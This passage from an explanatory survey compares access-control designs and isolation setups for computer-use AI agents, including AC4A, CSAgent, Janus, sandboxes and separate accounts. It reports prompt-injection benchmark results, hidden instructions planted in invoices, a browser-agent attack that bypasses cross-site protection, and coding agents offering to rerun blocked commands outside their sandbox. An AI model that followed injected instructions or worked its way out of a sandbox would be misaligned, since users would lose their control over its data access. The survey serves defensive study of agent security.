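Sharma and Grossman repeated the example with an agent that used Outlook's calendar in a browser. AC4A covered the protected parts of the page before the agent received it, and the agent reported that it couldn't see the schedule. After the user granted access to June, the week's events appeared, but the save button for new events stayed covered. The browser had already loaded the whole page before the grant, so under the four meanings of "touched", a program on the computer had the data but the model did not.

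AC4A's log comes closer than YoloFS's journal to what the owner of the tax file needs. It records when someone creates or removes a permission and every time the agent uses one, including to read data. If the log showed a blocked request at 13:20, a grant at 14:05 and the first successful read at 14:06, the owner could conclude that the agent hadn't read the protected data through AC4A before 14:06, as long as AC4A had been running the whole time.

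The conclusion also holds only if AC4A can identify the data it should protect. For a web page, someone has to write a file that links parts of the page to resources, and anything the file leaves out stays visible. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If a spreadsheet site changed its page layout, the tax figures could become visible without a permission, and probably without an entry in the log. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but they consider maintaining these files to be AC4A's main practical limitation.

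A developer's function can also be wrong. If it reports that a request needs only January when the answer runs to mid-February, AC4A checks permission only for January, and the February data is returned too. Permitted data can also reveal something about data the agent isn't permitted to see. For example, the label "weekly" on an event this week suggests that the event recurs in other weeks.

AC4A has a mode in which a model creates whatever permissions the agent turns out to need, so the log can include grants the user didn't make. Sharma and Grossman say that this mode offers no security beyond the log. Permissions last until someone removes them, and removing one has no effect if a broader one still covers the same data. If the user has granted both "2026" and "October 2026" and then removes the October permission, the agent can still read October under the permission for the year.

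The evidence for AC4A is two demonstrations: a game of tic-tac-toe and a trip that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. In the second, the agent booked a flight with the user's permission but couldn't read the credit card. There are no figures for failed tasks, delays or the number of prompts. A user who has to grant access to each month and each flight separately might see many prompts.

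### CSAgent: rules that depend on what the user asked for

CSAgent, which Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, tries to avoid most prompts by working out from the user's request what the agent needs to do. They derive the rules before the user has asked for anything.

A language model first reads the documentation of an application's functions, or the source code if people operate the application by clicking. It marks each function as harmless, dangerous, or safe under certain conditions. For each function in the last group, it lists the purposes a user might have and writes conditions for each purpose. For example, a file deleted to free up space must be old and in a temporary folder, while a particular file can be deleted only if the user's request mentions it. Developers can correct these rules,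 which are the same for every user.

Earlier systems had a model write new rules for each request, but Gong and colleagues found that such rules vary. When a model wrote rules for the same function several times at its lowest randomness setting, the versions scored only about 0.76 for similarity, where 1 means identical.

While the agent works, a second model reads the user's request and picks the matching purpose. Before each action, ordinary code checks the conditions. If the action is a click, CSAgent identifies the button at that position and looks up the function behind it. If an action fails the check, CSAgent sends it to the user for a decision or back to the agent with a hint. The second model reads the user's request but not the invoices, so a line hidden in an invoice can't easily change the purpose.

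A sensible rule for the tax file would let the agent open it only if the request mentions taxes. CSAgent has such a rule only if the first model wrote one. Gong and colleagues offer a proof that no unsafe action gets through, but the proof counts an action as safe if the rules permit it or if the model marked the function as harmless. If the rules wrongly let the agent read a file, the proof still counts that as safe.

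#### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can divert an agent from its task. The table gives the results for the benchmark's four sets of tools.

| Tools | Successful attacks, without and with CSAgent | User's tasks completed under attack, without and with CSAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 45.1% → 0% | 59.7% → 41.0% |
| Slack | 85.7% → 0% | 64.8% → 18.1% |
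| Travel | 51.4% → 7.9% | 27.1% → 32.1% |
| Office work | 6.4% → 0% | 63.4% → 50.7% |

CSAgent provides strong protection but prevents a lot of useful work, especially with Slack. It treated web pages and email as untrusted, and many of the tasks depended on them. The researchers ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could have approved the action and let the agent continue. Each task completed this way would require at least one permission prompt.

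The paper's main result is that CSAgent blocks 99.36% of attacks. This figure is based on the geometric mean of the attack success rates on three benchmarks (1.97%, 0.11% and 1.21%), which gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average. With an ordinary average, the share blocked would be 98.9%. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers paired a request with an action that didn't fit it and checked whether CSAgent detected the mismatch, without attacking an agent.

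Across the three benchmarks, task completion fell by 9.33% on average and the work took 6.83% longer. The delay was under 5% on two of them but 48% on AgentDojo.

A more basic problem for the tax file is that CSAgent checks what the agent does to a button or a function, but Gong and colleagues describe no check on what the agent sees. An agent that works through the screen has to look at it, so a screenshot could still capture an open tax sheet. The tests of graphical applications ran on Android, so they provide little evidence about desktop computers, where several windows are often visible at once.

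A prompt from CSAgent, like one from an automatic reviewer, would be poor evidence about earlier access, because any number of actions may have passed the check before the prompt appeared. CSAgent's record of its checks would be more useful, since it includes the user's request, the rule and the outcome, but users can opt out of it.

### Janus: comparing ways to involve the user

YoloFS, AC4A and CSAgent all need the user's input at some point, and the user may be tired or in a hurry. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways of getting that input. The paper implements six permission assistants, which differ in how much they leave to the user, and runs them in three scenarios. Three kinds of synthetic responder, which are programs, answer the prompts in place of people.

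User input considerably affected privacy and security. Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking for the details of a family reunion. Often only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. Help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding, but the results also depended on whether the simulated user had permission fatigue. No assistant was best in every situation.

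One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan notes that the Janus results show a rule that suits one case may not suit a later one. Approving one invoice could therefore also give access to the tax file, as with AgentBouncer.

Synthetic responders let researchers try many designs cheaply, but they can't show how much effort an assistant saves a real person. Yan's participants approved many reads that the task didn't need, which is a reason to test the better designs with people too. Janus also compares ways of making decisions, but it doesn't block any route of access by itself. A developer could use it to choose when a system like YoloFS should prompt the user.

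### What users can set up now

Someone who wants a boundary today can use tools that long predate AI agents. These tools are cruder than the prototypes because they mostly isolate the agent and leave the user to give it what it needs.

#### A separate user account

The user can create a second account on the computer, without administrator rights, and run the agent there. Ordinary file permissions keep the agent out of the first account's Documents folder. The second account also has its own desktop and clipboard, so the agent couldn't capture the tax sheet in a screenshot or read the account number copied at 13:50.

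The agent's account can still open shared folders, and it may be able to open external drives and folders that the user created directly in the home folder. The user can check by trying to open the tax file from the agent's account. The early version of Windows' agent workspace removed this protection from Documents by giving the agent's account access to that folder.

#### A virtual machine

A virtual machine isolates an agent more, but only if the whole agent runs inside it. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, but that doesn't prevent screenshots of the user's real desktop. The user also has to turn off shared folders and the shared clipboard, which many virtual machine programs offer.

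Using a second computer has much the same effect. *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*, a question on Apple's developer site, considers a dedicated Mac for Codex because a faulty script there could damage only replaceable project files.

#### A sandboxed shell

That writer had first tried Codex's sandbox. Most of the work ran inside it without prompts, but transcribing speech needed the Mac's graphics processor, which the sandbox blocked. Codex had to ask for permission to run the job outside the sandbox, so a process meant to run unattended stopped until someone approved the request.

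Of the 290 reports in the YoloFS study, 41 involve a misfit like this. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default, and both offer to rerun a failed command without it. Because of these reruns, Codex needed 1.8 tool calls in the routine tasks, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. If the user approves a rerun, the command may also be able to read the tax file, because it runs outside the sandbox.

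Some sandboxes fix the list of visible files when they start, so adding a folder requires a restart. Zhong and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it helps establish when access became possible. If the sandbox left out the tax file until the user restarted it at 14:05, no command inside it could have read the file before then. This holds only if the sandbox limits reading, since one that limits only writing would leave the tax file readable from the start.

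#### A file picker

A file picker can give access to a single file. When someone uploads three invoices to a chat in a web browser, the site receives those three files and can't access the rest of the folder. If the user uploads a tax file at 14:05, the site had no access to it through the picker before then. However, the user has to find every file, which may be the job they wanted the agent to do.

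A program installed on the computer is different, because it may have ways to read files other than the picker. Users should also choose single files rather than a whole folder, for the reason Oakley's tests on the Mac showed.

#### Which routes stay open

"Not covered" in the table means that the tool does nothing about a route. Another setting may still close it.

| Tool | Tax file on the disk | Tax sheet open on the user's screen | Copied account number | Online copy |
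|---|---|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Closed to commands until a rule or the user allows reading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AC4A | Not covered in the demonstrations | Only pages in the agent's browser | Not covered | Closed until a grant, if someone has mapped the site |
| CSAgent | Depends on the rules for each command | Not covered | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
| Separate account | Closed, apart from shared locations | Closed | Closed | Open if the agent's account is signed in |
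| Virtual machine | Closed if folder sharing is off | Closed | Closed if clipboard sharing is off | Open if the machine is signed in |
| Sandboxed shell | Closed to commands inside it, if it limits reading | Not covered | Depends on the sandbox | Not covered for connectors and the browser |
| File picker in a web browser | Closed until the user chooses the file | Closed, unless the user shares the screen | Closed until the user pastes it or allows access | Not covered for connectors |

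People are most likely to overlook the online copy. A user may set up a virtual machine and then sign in to Google Drive inside it to fetch the invoices, which also gives the agent the tax file. A browser normally prevents one website from reading another, but this protection may fail when an agent controls the browser. According to UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that prompt injections could use browser agents to bypass it, and they demonstrated a full attack on ChatGPT Atlas. It is safer to copy the invoices into the virtual machine by hand, or to share only the invoices folder with a separate online account.

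Signing in to the same ChatGPT or Claude account as before may also bring notes from earlier sessions into the virtual machine.

None of these studies measured how much time a separate account, a virtual machine or a file picker adds, or how many tasks fail because of it. For sorting invoices, a separate account without the user's online logins probably gives the most protection for the effort, since it takes a few minutes to set up and blocks the agent's access to the user's disk, screen and clipboard. It would be a poor choice for someone who wants the agent to work in applications they already have open.
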